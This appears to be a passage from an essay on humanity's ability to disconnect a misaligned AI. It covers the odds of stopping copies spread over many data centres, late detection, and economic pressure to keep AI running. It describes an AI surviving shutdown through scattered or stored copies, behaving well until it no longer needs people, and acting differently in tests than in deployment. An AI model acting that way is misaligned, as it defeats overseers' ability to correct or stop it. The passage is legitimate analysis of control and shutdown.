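To see how well disconnection works against copies, suppose an AI runs at several sites of equal size and people have a 95 per cent chance of stopping each one, independently of the others.

| Number of sites | Average share of computing stopped | Chance of stopping every site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 95% | 60% |
| 50 | 95% | 8% |
| 100 | 95% | 0.6% |

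If the AI ran at 100 sites, people trying to cut off its power would almost certainly miss at least one, but they would still take away most of its computing. That could help a lot if the AI needed many chips to do harm, for instance to run thousands of copies of itself or to conduct research. It would help much less if one surviving copy could do the damage. A stored copy needs no electricity and could be started again later, so people would have to keep control of the large sites for as long as any copy existed.

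The 95 per cent figure is too high if some sites are in countries that refuse to help. If half the computing is in such countries and nobody can stop it there, the average share of computing stopped falls from 95 to 47.5 per cent, and the chance of stopping every site falls to zero.

### Noticing too late

Even the fastest way to withhold equipment or power is useless if nobody knows there is a reason to use it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no clear agreement on which warning signs matter most. AI companies' published safety policies also set no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Detection relies mainly on tests before release and on monitoring by the developers, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. The report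 warns that containment could fail if an AI gained control of significant resources before anyone detected the danger.

Leverage could make the problem worse by giving a misaligned AI another reason to behave well until it no longer needed people. Temporary good behaviour has some value, but it would also deprive people of the misbehaviour they were waiting for as a warning.

Somani and colleagues recommend clear procedures for raising the alarm, regular exercises, protection for employees who report problems, and government tracking of computing resources. These measures would mostly help people decide faster. In the earlier example, cutting the decision from 10 days to one would give people 26 days to spare instead of 17. No amount of preparation would be enough if they took 90 days to notice.

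Slow-acting measures have some use against a hidden danger because governments can apply them without first identifying a misaligned AI. A general limit on new power for data centres, for example, would restrict misaligned and well-behaved systems alike. But it would also burden everyone, and it would need political support from people who had seen no sign of danger.

### Companies and governments that want the AI running

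When a data centre stops, its owner and customers lose money. A government may also worry that a rival country will keep its own AI running and gain an advantage. Officials could therefore hesitate to disconnect a site even if they had the legal power and good evidence for doing so. Kazakhstan's cryptocurrency miners were fairly easy to disconnect because few other people relied on them. The largest AI companies have far more customers and political influence.

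Governments that agreed to stop together could at least check one another's large sites, because satellites can see most of them and a running data centre gives off a great deal of heat. This would make an agreement easier to enforce than one about software, but the checks would miss small or hidden sites and wouldn't make any government sign the agreement.

*Takeover Not Required*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), predicts that an AI won't have to seize power grids or financial systems, because people will willingly hand them over. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, and the essay is one of a series in which individual writers give their own views. It compares two investment firms with equally good AI systems. One firm has staff who check every trade the AI recommends, while the other follows the advice without checking.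 Once the AI is better than human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can trade much faster. The same pressure to stop checking an AI's work would apply wherever the checks slowed it down.

People would then find it very hard to go back. In the essay's example, a hospital saves 100 lives a week without AI and 200 with it, so switching the AI off would mean losing 100 patients a week who could have lived. Each better system would make disconnecting harder. Experts would also disagree about whether the danger was real, and opponents of a shutdown would need only enough support to block it. The essay cites the death of Thomas Edison in 1931, when the US government considered cutting off the country's electricity for two minutes in his honour. After an outcry over the cost and the danger, President Hoover settled for a voluntary dimming of the lights.

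This is a strong argument against relying on a shutdown of all AI at short notice. It is a weaker argument against disconnecting one site or one model, because a hospital with a tested fallback, such as another company's AI or an older model, could avoid losing those patients. The fallback helps little if every available system is a copy of the same misaligned model.

If the essay is right about the pressure to hand over control, people will lose more by disconnecting AI as the systems become more capable. People would have the most leverage while AI systems were still fairly weak, but they would also have the least evidence then that they needed to use it.
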